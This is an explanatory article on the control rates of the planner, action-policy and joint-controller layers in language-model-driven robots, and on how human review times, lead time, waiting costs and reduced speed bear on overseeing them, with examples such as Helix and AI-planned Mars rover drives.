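# Control rates in language-model-driven robots and where human review could fit

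## What are the layers of a language-model-driven robot, and why do they run at different speeds?

A language-model-driven robot is a robot that uses a large language model, or a related model that also takes in images, to work out what to do when someone makes a request in ordinary words. The language model rarely drives the motors itself. Engineers put other software in between, and the usual arrangement has three layers:

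- The **planner** is a language model or vision-language model that turns a request into steps or goals.
- The **action policy** turns camera images and an instruction into movement targets, such as the angle each joint should reach next. It is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in images and text and puts out movements.
- The **joint controller** turns those targets into motor commands.

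Many humanoid robots pair a planning model with a VLA in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The joint controller is the layer below both.

The layers run at very different speeds. A planner may produce a new output once a second, or only once per task. An action policy produces tens or hundreds of outputs a second, and a joint controller typically produces hundreds to thousands. The number of new outputs per second is the layer's control rate, measured in hertz (Hz). This rate matters for human oversight because a person needs time to review an output to stop a bad one before it takes effect, and a thousand outputs a second is too fast for that.

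### A mug of tea in 60 seconds

For example, suppose a robot has a wheeled base and two arms with seven joints each, 14 in all. A seated person asks for tea, and the robot has 60 seconds to bring a mug of hot tea from the kitchen counter. The planner splits this task into about six subtasks, which are steps of a plan that usually last several seconds each: drive to the counter, find the mug, grasp it, lift it clear, carry it to the chair, and hold it out until the person has a firm grip.

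Now follow "grasp the mug" downwards. The planner hands that instruction to the action policy. The policy combines it with the latest camera images and the current joint angles and puts out 14 numbers, one target angle per joint. The joint controller then reads each joint's actual angle and speed and computes how hard the motor should turn. A common rule for this is

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

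where $\tau$ is the torque, $q^{*}$ the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The stiffness $k_p$ sets how strongly the motor pulls towards the target, and the damping $k_d$ brakes the movement so that the joint does not swing past. If a new target arrives every 20 milliseconds and the controller runs at 1,000 Hz, it applies the rule 20 times per target, each time with fresh readings.

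The counts below are illustrative. They assume round rates of 1, 50 and 1,000 Hz, and they leave out the wheels and the grippers.

| Output | Assumed rate | Outputs in 60 seconds | Individual numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks | one every 10 seconds or so | about 6 | none, these are words |
| Planner updates | 1 Hz | 60 | none, these are words |
| Actions (14 joint targets each) | 50 Hz | 3,000 | 42,000 |
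| Controller commands (14 motor commands each) | 1,000 Hz | 60,000 | 840,000 |

The planner updates 60 times over only six subtasks, so most updates leave the instruction unchanged while an action such as a grasp is still under way. Each subtask is a phrase of three or four words that covers about 500 actions and 10,000 controller commands.

### Why one speed will not do

The most obvious reason for the different speeds is that physical events happen quickly, while the meaning of the scene hardly changes. A falling object drops a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, so a mug that slips off a 75 cm counter hits the floor in about 0.39 seconds. A planner that samples the scene once a second can miss the whole fall. Starting from rest, the mug falls 2 mm in the interval between two actions at 50 Hz, and a two-hundredth of a millimetre in the interval between two controller commands. A standing body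 tips like an upside-down pendulum, and if its centre of mass is a metre up, a small lean nearly triples every third of a second unless something counters it. Which object is the mug and who asked for it stay the same for the whole minute.

*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), says that the useful response time depends on the physical process, so slow task planning can coexist with rapid correction of contact as long as their outputs stay consistent. The body and surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes, so a target that was right when the policy computed it can be out of date by the time the arm gets there.

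Sensors are another reason the layers run at different speeds. *LeVERB* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot whose cameras deliver 30 frames a second, while its software reads the joint and motion sensors at 500 Hz. A layer that depends on images gains no new visual information by running faster than the camera. Images can also leave an object's weight, its friction and the state of contact uncertain, as Gao and colleagues note, and these are among the things that matter most in a grasp. To catch a slipping mug, a robot relies largely on touch and joint sensors, which it can read quickly.

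Computing also limits the planner's speed. *Helix*, which the American company Figure built to control the upper body of its humanoid robots, has a planner with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a network) that runs at 7 to 9 Hz, and an action policy with 80 million that runs at 200 Hz. At two bytes each, the planner's parameters take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of them for every output. That requires roughly 110 gigabytes a second at 8 Hz and would require 14 terabytes a second at 1,000 Hz, far beyond the low-power processors that these robots carry. A network of 10 million parameters would need only 20 gigabytes a second at 1,000 Hz. A faster chip or a smaller planner would allow a higher rate, but a smaller model generally has less of the broad knowledge that was the reason for using a language model.

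The last reason comes from control theory. When one control loop commands another, engineers usually want the inner loop to respond several times faster than the outer one, and five to ten times faster is a common rule of thumb. Suppose the policy issues relative movements, and an image shows the hand 2 cm to the right of the mug's handle. The policy commands a move of 2 cm to the left. If the joint controller has nearly finished that move when the next image arrives, the policy only has to correct the small remaining error. If the joint controller is as slow as the policy, the next image shows a hand that has barely started moving, and the policy commands most of the 2 cm again. The hand then overshoots, the policy commands it back, and the hand swings from side to side.

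That rule applies when both loops correct the same thing, in this case the hand's position. A planner that names the next subtask does not correct the hand's position, so the ratio between the policy's rate and the planner's is much less constrained. In published systems, it ranges from two to many thousands.

Layered robot control predates language models. James Albus, at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developed a hierarchy for robot control from the 1970s onwards in which each level breaks its commands into simpler ones for the level below. In his 1991 outline of the theory, control bandwidth falls about tenfold with each level up, and planning horizons grow by about the same factor. In the 1990s several groups arrived at what Erann Gat described in 1998 as the three-layer architecture, with a controller for fast feedback, a sequencer that picks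 the next behaviour, and a deliberator for slow planning. Neural networks now fill the upper layers, and in some robots all of them. The layers represent different functions more than separate components. Gao and colleagues point out that one model can perform several of the functions, or that learned and hand-engineered parts can share them.

### The rates that developers publish

Helix is a useful example because Figure describes how its layers run together. The planner takes in camera images, the robot's state and a spoken or typed command, and condenses the relevant information into a latent vector, a list of numbers that one network passes to another and that people can't read directly as words. It writes this vector to shared memory 7 to 9 times a second, overwriting the old one. The action policy runs as a separate process on its own processor. Every 5 milliseconds, without waiting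 for the planner, it reads the newest image, the newest robot state and the latent vector in memory, and outputs targets for 35 degrees of freedom in the wrists, fingers, torso and head. At these rates, it uses each latent vector for about 22 to 29 actions.

The successor adds a layer below the action policy, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. The policy now sends joint targets for the whole body at 200 Hz to a 10-million-parameter network, which issues motor-level commands at 1,000 Hz and handles balance and contact. This network replaces hand-written control code. Figure no longer gives a rate for the planner, saying only that it reasons "slowly about goals". In the company's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, in a sequence of 61 separate walking and handling actions, or about one every four seconds. If the stated rates held throughout,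 the policy produced 48,000 outputs in that time and the controller issued 240,000 commands.

Academic and industrial groups have published similar splits. The planner in LeVERB runs at 10 Hz on a desktop computer and passes a latent vector to a small policy on the robot, which runs at 50 Hz and holds each vector for five steps. The policy receives only the latent vector and the body's own sensor readings, not images. The 10 Hz figure is weaker evidence about physical robots, because Xue and colleagues recorded the latent vectors in simulation and played them back for those tests, so the planner was not responding to images from the real robot.

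*NebulaVLA* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE with a planner that runs at about 10 Hz and an action policy that runs at about 20 Hz. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots released in March 2025, also has two parts, a vision-language model that runs at 10 Hz and an action network that runs at 120 Hz. The π models from the American company Physical Intelligence have a more compact design. π0, from 2024, is a single VLA with 3.3 billion parameters that controls robots at up to 50 Hz without a separate planner.

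Google DeepMind publishes much less. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), and a VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, which moves the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers connect a VLA or a navigation program to the planner as a tool it can call, and that the planner can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. Neither announcement gives a control rate or a model size.

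The table also includes a set-up from the University of California, San Diego and NVIDIA that puts OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on top of a π0.5 policy (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*). "Undisclosed" means that the developer's description gives no figure.

| System | Planner | Action policy | Joint controller | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
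| Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz | 80 million, 200 Hz | undisclosed | Figure |
| Helix 02 | undisclosed | size undisclosed, 200 Hz | 10 million, 1,000 Hz | Figure |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34 billion, 10 Hz | about 0.9 billion, 120 Hz | depends on the robot | NVIDIA |
| LeVERB | 103 million trainable, 10 Hz | two-layer network, 50 Hz | rate undisclosed | Xue and colleagues |
| NebulaVLA | size undisclosed, about 10 Hz | size undisclosed, about 20 Hz | undisclosed | Zhao and colleagues |
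| π0 | no separate planner | 3.3 billion, up to 50 Hz | depends on the robot | Physical Intelligence |
| π0.5 with GPT-6 Astra | size undisclosed, no fixed rate | 2-billion-class backbone plus 300-million action network, 30 Hz intended | undisclosed | Kim and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics 2 with ER 2 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | Parada, Hansen and Xu |

The joint-controller column is the emptiest, largely because most research groups use whatever the robot's manufacturer supplies and see no need to report it.

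The planner column covers a wide range of speeds, so "one hertz" is only a rough middle value. In simulated household tasks, Kim and colleagues had Anthropic's model Fable 5 write the full list of steps once, at the start, from the goal and the first camera images. Their kitchen tasks needed two to four steps and could run for up to 6,000 simulator steps. The fastest planners, in Helix, LeVERB, GR00T N1 and NebulaVLA, update about ten times a second. Google's system may fall in between. Parada describes task sequences of several minutes that involve "hundreds of decisions", which would be on the order of one a second if the planner makes those decisions.

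Planner rates vary partly because the word "planner" covers different jobs. At each update, the original Helix planner re-encodes the current scene together with a command that someone has already given, such as "pick up the ketchup", so that the policy's goal stays up to date as objects move. It does not write a new list of steps each time. Choosing the next subtask happens much less often. In the tea example, a planner of the Helix type would refresh its latent vector about 480 times in the minute, but there would still be about six subtasks.

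### Control rate, latency and action chunks

The latency of a layer is the time from an observation to the output computed from it. It equals the inverse of the control rate if the policy computes one action per image and finishes it before taking the next image, so a 50 Hz policy of this kind would have a latency of 20 milliseconds. Many current policies instead compute an action chunk, a short sequence of future movement targets, all at once. The robot carries out that chunk while the network computes the next, so the control rate alone doesn't determine the latency.

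Write $f$ for the control rate, $H$ for the number of actions in a chunk, $k$ for the number that the robot carries out before it switches to a newer chunk, and $L$ for the latency. Then

- a chunk covers $H/f$ seconds of movement,
- the network runs $f/k$ times a second,
- and the last action before a switch rests on images that are about $L + k/f$ seconds old.

Suppose the tea robot's network produces chunks of 50 actions, the robot uses 25 of each, and the latency is 100 milliseconds (these numbers are again illustrative). At 50 Hz, each chunk covers one second, and because the robot uses only half of it, the network runs twice a second. The minute's 3,000 actions therefore come from 120 runs of the network. The robot acts on images up to 0.6 seconds old, which is longer than the mug takes to fall from the counter. The arm gets a new target every 20 milliseconds, but the network processes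 new images of the mug only every half second.

The layers of one robot can also have different latencies, so the policy combines information of different ages. In Helix, the policy receives the newest image together with a latent vector that the planner computed from an older image. Figure trains for this by giving the planner older inputs than the policy, offset to match the delay on the real robot. Without this offset, the policy would learn from pairs of inputs that never occur together in use.

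The arm can jerk when it switches from one chunk to the next, because the new chunk starts from an observation taken while the old one was still running, and its first target may not match the arm's current position. Zhao and colleagues address this by having the network generate each chunk as a continuation of the last. Their policy builds a chunk by removing noise from random numbers in several passes. After every pass, the software reinserts up to three actions from the old chunk that the robot has not yet carried out, so the rest of the new chunk has to follow on from them. In ten trials on a physical robot, this reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by an average of about 26% across seven joints.

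The same paper compares latency with and without separate rates. Average latency was 115 milliseconds when the planner and policy ran at the same rate, and 42 milliseconds when the planner ran at its own slower rate. At 20 Hz there are 50 milliseconds between actions, so the two-rate version can barely compute each action from a fresh image, and the single-rate version cannot. Success in picking and placing objects also rose from 87% to 92%, though this is one company's result on its own system.

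These rates are all nominal unless someone has measured them on the robot, as Kim and colleagues did. Their π0.5 policy predicts ten actions at a time and should issue them at 30 Hz, so that a chunk lasts 333 milliseconds. Later bench measurements gave 18.5 to 19.9 Hz. An early diagnostic run had instead counted complete cycles from camera to action, and found 3.38 a second. If each cycle yields one chunk, a new chunk arrives about every 296 milliseconds, just before the old one runs out. The policy ran on a remote machine, and the camera, image processing, network connection and model all added to the time. Kim and colleagues warn that neither figure establishes the rate during the actual task trials.

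Because the policy outputs absolute joint angles, a shortfall of this size makes the robot perform the same movement more slowly, taking half a second instead of a third for every ten actions. A tea robot with a nominal rate of 50 Hz and the same proportional shortfall would issue about 1,900 actions in its minute instead of 3,000, and would probably finish late. The published figures for the other systems in the table may be accurate, but most of the announcements do not describe how the rates were measured.

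### General-purpose models at the controls

General-purpose models may now be good enough to do the work of several layers. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by giving GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 direct control of a small, cheap robot arm with five joints and a gripper. The models had five human demonstrations per task to learn from and up to an hour per attempt. Astra stacked cups in 8 of 10 trials. It closed a lid, which needs precise contact, in only 2 of 10, and Fable 5 never did. With short examples of how to correct a misaligned grip, Astra closed the lid in 5 trials and Fable 5 in 2.

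A language model can control a robot directly, but slowly. Astra did so by outputting joint commands, which the motors' own controllers carried out. When it collected training data this way, episodes took tens of minutes, and some ran past 100. Astra on its own was then compared with Astra as a planner above the fast π0.5 policy, with 20 trials per task. Adding the policy cut the mean time of successful trials by roughly 40 to 60%. Folding a cloth went from 31.4 to 16.3 minutes, with success unchanged at 55%. Adding the planner raised the success rate across four tasks from 51% with the policy alone to 65%. The robot still paused between segments while it waited for Astra, so even the layered system was slow. But at least on speed, the comparison favours keeping the layers, with one of the strongest models available in 2026 as the planner.

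Google's newest robot system also separates planning from movement control. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it on 10 November 2026 as a vision-language-action model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes an embodied-reasoning model that plans from instructions and video, and a separate component that generates the movement commands. Google's large general model, Gemini 4 Argon, helped produce simulations for training.

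According to UA.News, Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds latency. Planning can tolerate the delay, and action chunks can cover some of it for movement. The joint controller cannot run in the cloud, because at 1,000 Hz it has only one millisecond per command. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in that time, so a data centre more than 100 km away could not receive a signal and return a command in time, even if it computed the command instantly.

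## How long does a person need to check an output, and what happens while the robot waits?

People are far slower than the control rates that developers publish, but how much this matters depends on what they are trying to do. Review means that a person examines an output and has the power to stop or change it, either before it takes effect or while it does. Someone overseeing the tea robot could review its work in three ways, and could also look back once the tea has arrived:

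- Approve a step before the robot moves. The planner proposes "grasp the mug", and the robot starts only after the person agrees.
- Interrupt a movement. The robot is already reaching for the mug, and the person stops it.
- Correct a movement. The person points to a different mug, or guides the hand to the handle.
- Audit the record afterwards. This cannot undo a spill, so it does not count as review, but it may prevent the next one.

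A person has no fixed deadline for approving an action as long as the robot can stand still while it waits. An interruption has to come before the harm occurs. A correction usually takes longer than an interruption because the person also has to work out what the robot should do instead and communicate it. Reviewers can take as long as they like over an audit, provided they finish before the robot repeats the action.

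### How quickly people respond

A person can interrupt a robot fastest by pressing a button when already waiting for a signal. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button whenever a black-and-white target appeared on a screen. The participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the screen and the mouse. A mug that slips off the counter falls 22 cm in 213 milliseconds. The participants had practised, and a new target appeared every 1 to 1.8 seconds, so these times are close to the minimum.

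A reviewer usually has to decide whether something is wrong before pressing anything. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this kind on 1,466 adults from the same group of volunteers. They pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. Their average response time rose to 550 milliseconds, by which time a dropped mug would have hit the floor. They took about 575 milliseconds to reject a letter that matched the blue P in either colour or shape, and 527 to reject one that matched it in neither. They also made about twice as many errors on the similar letters. By analogy, a reviewer would find it harder to catch a robot reaching for the wrong one of two similar mugs than a robot reaching for a plate instead of a mug.

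Overall, 6.5% of responses were wrong. That figure does not apply to robots, because the software showed the letters faster after correct answers and slower after wrong ones, which pushed people towards the speed at which they began to make mistakes.

Research on automated driving comes closer to the reviewer's situation, because drivers have to notice a problem, understand it and move their hands. Takeover time runs from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

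Drivers averaged 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to motivation, since a driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and sit up properly first. In studies that compared conditions directly, drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. A person who answers messages between reviews of a robot's outputs would probably be slower for the same reason. One earlier review discussed in the paper concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

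Nearly all the studies behind these figures used driving simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. The figures also measure when a driver acted but not whether the action was a good one. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reports an average of just 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers may have been faster because they were already watching the road and expecting trouble. A person at home with a robot would not always be that alert.

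Reading adds to the time when the output is a written plan. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. A four-word subtask takes about a second to read, and the tea robot's whole plan of six subtasks takes about six seconds. If the planner printed a four-word instruction at each of its 60 updates in the minute, a reviewer could just about read all 240 words but would have no time left to look at the robot. A planner running at 10 Hz would be ten times too fast to read, even if all its outputs were in words.

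Besides reading the step, the reviewer has to look at the scene, find the mug, and decide whether grasping it makes sense. None of these studies measured someone doing that for a robot. The calculations below assume 3 seconds per review: about 1 second for reading, 0.5 seconds for deciding, and 1.5 seconds for looking. The true figure could easily be several times higher if the scene is unfamiliar or the reviewer has just been doing something else.

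### Ten bits a second

Another way to estimate human speed is to measure how quickly a person can turn information into action. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed many tasks in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and arrived at roughly 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that in typing, for example, the estimate counts which key a person presses, because that changes the text, but not slight differences in how hard they press it.

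At this rate, a person could pick one of eight objects on the counter in about 0.3 seconds, since that choice takes three bits. Setting one joint angle to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits. Each action of the tea robot sets 14 joint angles, so specifying one from scratch would take 140 bits, or 14 seconds, and the robot would perform 700 actions in that time. This estimate is too high, because each action closely resembles the one before it and most of the numbers are predictable. But it helps explain why people prefer to correct a robot by naming a different object rather than by typing in joint angles.

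At 10 bits a second, a yes or no would take at most a tenth of a second, because it contains at most one bit. This rate can't be used as a reaction time, because the person first has to look at the scene and understand it.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out the continuous control of the body, such as the adjustments that keep a person upright or stop a cup from slipping. The nervous system makes these adjustments quickly and without deliberate choice. If the critics are right, the way a person corrects the robot matters a great deal, because someone who guides the arm by hand, or steers it with a controller that copies their movements, can use this faster skill. For someone who judges a written plan or a list of angles, which doesn't draw on this skill, 10 bits a second is probably a fair guide.

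### When the robot can keep moving

A robot does not have to stop for every review. The lead time of an output is the time from the moment when the robot settles on it to the moment when it takes effect. If a person can finish the review within that time, the robot can keep moving. Write $r$ for the review time, $d$ for the link delay (the time for the output to reach the person and for the answer to come back), and $T$ for the lead time. Then the condition is

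$$r + d \le T$$

Suppose the tea robot chooses "carry it to the chair" as it starts lifting the mug clear, about 10 seconds before it needs the instruction. With 3 seconds of review and a link delay of 0.2 seconds, the reviewer's answer arrives 6.8 seconds early. If the robot chooses the step only after lifting the mug, there is no lead time and it waits 3.2 seconds. Google DeepMind's planner could provide this lead time because it can work out the next step during the current one. The lower layers allow much less, at most about a second within an action chunk in the tea example and less than a millisecond for a controller command.

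The reviewer also has to keep up over time. If a robot produces a step every second and each takes 3 seconds to review, a queue builds up, and any fixed lead time eventually runs out. If each robot produces a step every 10 seconds, one person could in principle oversee three robots, but would have only one second in ten to spare.

Some reviews take much longer than others, so a lead time equal to the average review time would be too short for a large share of them. A designer who wants few late answers needs a lead time well above the average. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the spread.

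The robot also needs a rule for late answers. If it must wait for approval before it acts, a late answer delays it. It could instead proceed unless the reviewer objects, which keeps it moving. But then a late objection doesn't stop the step, and a reviewer who has left the room has the same effect as one who approves everything, so this rule provides review only if someone is watching.

### What waiting costs

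When there is no useful lead time, the robot has to stop for each review. If each segment contains $m$ seconds of movement and needs $r$ seconds of review, the robot spends

$$\frac{m}{m+r}$$

of its time moving. The table gives this share for three review times and four lengths of segment, starting with a single action at 50 Hz. It ignores the link delay, which simply adds to the review time.

| Movement per review | 1 s of review | 3 s of review | 10 s of review |
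|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s (one action) | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 s | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 10 s (one subtask) | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| 60 s (the whole task) | 98% | 95% | 86% |

If the tea robot stops for a 3-second review of each of its six subtasks, the one-minute task takes 18 seconds longer. Reviewing each of its 3,000 actions at the same speed would add two and a half hours. For the robot to keep moving 90% of the time, each review has to cover movement that lasts at least nine times as long as the review, or 27 seconds of movement for a 3-second review.

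The columns make long segments look slightly better than they are. A longer segment usually takes more time to review because it has more steps to read and more that could go wrong. Approving the whole tea plan might take 10 seconds instead of 3, which would lower the share from 95% to 86%. That is still much better than stopping six times, but the person has to judge the handover before the robot has found the mug.

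Human review adds relatively little time to a task when the robot is slow. In the cloth-folding trials by Kim and colleagues, successful attempts with GPT-6 Astra as the planner took 16.3 minutes on average. Twenty stops of 3 seconds each would have added one minute. If robots become faster but people review at the same speed, the same number of reviews will take up a larger share of each task.

### What can change during the wait

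Waiting can also make an approval out of date. The reviewer approves a step based on how the scene looked when the planner proposed it, but someone may have moved the chair or picked up the mug before the robot acts.

As a simple model, suppose that something relevant in a busy kitchen changes at random, once every 30 seconds on average. A 3-second review then has about a 10% chance of being out of date when it ends, and a 30-second review has a 63% chance, so a reviewer who takes longer to be careful could be more likely to approve an action after the scene has changed. If the robot needs a new review after every change, and notices changes only when a review ends, it needs $e^{r/30}$ reviews per step on average, where $r$ is the length of a review in seconds. For 30-second reviews, that is 2.7 reviews per step, or about 82 seconds of waiting.

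A robot can gain lead time by planning further ahead, but this has the same problem. The earlier the robot fixes a step, the older the information behind it will be when it carries out the step.

In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how old information affects a VLA from the car maker Leapmotor. As in Helix, a small, fast part chooses the movements and reuses the slow part's last interpretation of the scene until a new one is ready. They tested it in simulation on ten table-top tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

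A policy trained with a fresh interpretation every 0.2 seconds succeeded in 97.5% of attempts at that rate. Its success rate fell to 82.9% when the interpretation was refreshed once a second, and to 61.4% when it was refreshed every two seconds. Even at the two-second setting, the interpretation was at most 1.5 seconds old when the policy used it to choose new movements.

Choosing new movements more often did not compensate for this. When the same policy computed a new action chunk every 50 milliseconds instead of every half second, its success rate fell further, from 61.4% to 26.9%. Yang and colleagues attributed the drop to jitter from switching chunks at every action.

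Most of the loss came from how the researchers trained the policy. When they included old interpretations in the training data, success at the two-second setting rose to 91.8%. They then gave the policy the age of each interpretation and greyed out parts of the older images, and success rose to 95.5%. On physical robots, a system trained this way averaged 90% success over seven tasks, while a version that reinterpreted the scene at every step averaged 92%.

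This experiment measures the effect of stale input on a model, which differs from a human reviewer's delay in two ways. First, the simulated robot kept moving while its interpretation grew old, so its own movements helped make the interpretation wrong. A robot that stands still during a review doesn't change the scene, and it can take new pictures before it starts again. Second, most of the simulated scenes stayed still unless the robot touched something, whereas people and pets move around a real home. The 61.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a robot would fail after a 2-second review, but it suggests that developers should train and test robots with the delays they will meet in use.

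The object may even be gone by the time a person approves the action. Yang and colleagues also gave their policy instructions that named objects missing from the scene. In informal tests, a version trained only on successful demonstrations still handled objects in essentially every attempt, for example by grasping an unrelated plate or knocking over a bottle. The researchers then added examples in which the right response was to do nothing, and trained the model to describe what it saw. After this training, the robot did not move when the named object was missing, and it still completed all 20 feasible attempts. Without such training, a robot that gets its approval just after someone has taken the mug away may well pick up something else.

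### Slowing down instead of stopping

A robot can also move slowly enough for a person to interrupt it in time. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, limits the speed of a robot's tool to 250 mm a second in reduced-speed manual mode. Workers typically use this mode to teach the robot a movement while standing close to it. The standard sets this limit so that people have enough time to get out of the way or stop the robot.

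Moving more slowly shortens the distance the robot travels before a person can stop it. Suppose a person takes 1 second to react and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. If the robot's hand moves at a constant speed until it stops, it covers 1.3 m at 1 m/s and about 0.33 m at 0.25 m/s. The table also gives distances for two of the measured human times, again with 0.3 seconds for stopping.

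| Human response | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 s (two-button choice) | 0.85 m | 0.21 m |
| 1 s (round figure) | 1.3 m | 0.33 m |
| 2.25 s (urgent driving takeover) | 2.55 m | 0.64 m |

These distances are slightly too long, because a robot slows down while it brakes, and a slower robot can usually stop in less time. But in every row, the robot covers most of the distance during the reaction time, so better brakes would help much less than a lower speed.

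The last row shows why 250 mm/s may not be safe everywhere. The limit assumes an attentive worker holding an enabling switch, which stops the robot when released. A distracted person at home might respond as slowly as a driver, and in that time a robot's hand holding hot tea would travel more than half a metre.

Slowing a robot down can take longer than stopping it for review. A 10-second movement at 1 m/s takes 40 seconds at 0.25 m/s, but only 13 seconds if the robot pauses for a 3-second review and then moves at full speed. However, moving slowly lets the person step in at any point during the movement, including when an unforeseeable problem appears, while approving a step beforehand gives no protection once the robot has started.

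A robot can also slow down for part of a movement to give the reviewer more time. If it has 2 seconds of work left when it proposes the next step, and the reviewer needs 3.2 seconds including the link delay, the robot can work at 63% of its normal speed and finish just as the answer arrives. This takes the same total time as stopping to wait, but avoids a halt and a restart.

Lower speed does not help with everything. A dropped mug falls just as fast however slowly the hand was moving. Some tasks, such as tossing an object into a bin, fail below a certain speed. A walking robot may need to keep moving to stay upright, so freezing can itself be dangerous.

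### Working with a long delay

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they began to plan for remote-controlled machines in space. In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of MIT had people operate a simple remote manipulator with a delay between each command and its visible result. The operators made a movement, stopped until they could see what it had done, and then made the next one, a strategy that became known as "move and wait".

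As a result, a task took roughly as long as it would without a delay, plus one delay for each movement. A 10-second task with five movements would take about 25 seconds with a 3-second delay. This is the same as the waiting formula, with the delay in place of the review, and doing more per wait again reduces the total time. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which a person sends goals and a computer near the machine handles the details. A planner above an action policy lets a person work in much the same way.

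The delay is far longer on Mars. In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude models to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover, which covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude used orbital images and data on the slope of the ground to produce a series of waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

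According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. JPL then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there.

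JPL's announcement says the route was made without input from human route planners, which is compatible with this account if JPL means only the first draft. Both descriptions come from organisations that took part, and two successful drives are little evidence of how often such plans would fail. But the sand ripples illustrate what review can add when the reviewer has information that the planner lacks.

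Review was practical here because the rover moves slowly and the ground hardly changes. On 10 December the rover drove for two and a half hours, averaging about 1.6 metres a minute. If a review took an hour, driving would still take up 71% of the combined time, and the rocks would still be where the orbital images had shown them. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this way of working to halve the time they spend planning routes.

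Engineers on Earth could not realistically interrupt the drive. A signal takes about 20 minutes each way, so even if an engineer sent a stop command immediately after seeing a problem, it would reach the rover at least 40 minutes after the problem arose. At its average speed, the rover would have driven another 66 metres by then. It instead relies on its own navigation system to steer around obstacles between waypoints.

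## What can a person inspect at the planner?

A person has more time to review the planner's output than that of any lower layer, but what they can learn from it depends on its form. Some planners choose from a list of skills, others write sentences or programs, and some output only numbers. The table shows how each form might look in the tea task, with rough times.

| Form of output | In the tea task | How long it stays in force |
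|---|---|---|
| Named skill | `grasp(mug)` | until the skill ends, often several seconds |
| Program code | a script for the whole errand | up to the full 60 seconds |
| Tool call | a request to the action policy: "grasp the mug by its handle" | until the tool finishes or the planner ends the call |
| Subtask in plain language | "pick up the blue mug" | about 10 seconds |
| Language motion | "move arm forward" | a second or less, though it may repeat |
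| Written reasoning | "The handle faces the wall, so turn the mug first" | a few seconds |
| Latent vector | a list of numbers | about a tenth of a second |

### Skills, code and tool calls

A named skill is an entry in a fixed list of things the robot can already do. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model scored how useful each skill would be for the request. A second score estimated whether the robot could perform the skill from where it stood, and the robot ran the skill with the best combined score. Someone who reads `grasp(mug)` learns which skill comes next and which object it applies to, but nothing about the grip or the speed. The list is finite, though, so a person can test every skill beforehand and remove any that should never run in a particular home, such as lighting the stove.

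A planner can also write a program. Google's Code as Policies, also from 2022, had a language model write Python code that called functions for seeing and moving. For the tea, part of the program might be:

```
mug = find("mug")
if temperature(mug) > 50:
    grasp(mug, part="handle")
else:
    say("The tea has gone cold.")
```

A reader can see from the program what the robot will do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, which isn't possible from a skill name. Engineers can also run the program in a simulator first, as JPL did with the rover's commands. But one approval may then cover the whole minute, and the reader has to know some Python. The code also leaves a lot out, because `grasp` may stand for an entire action policy.

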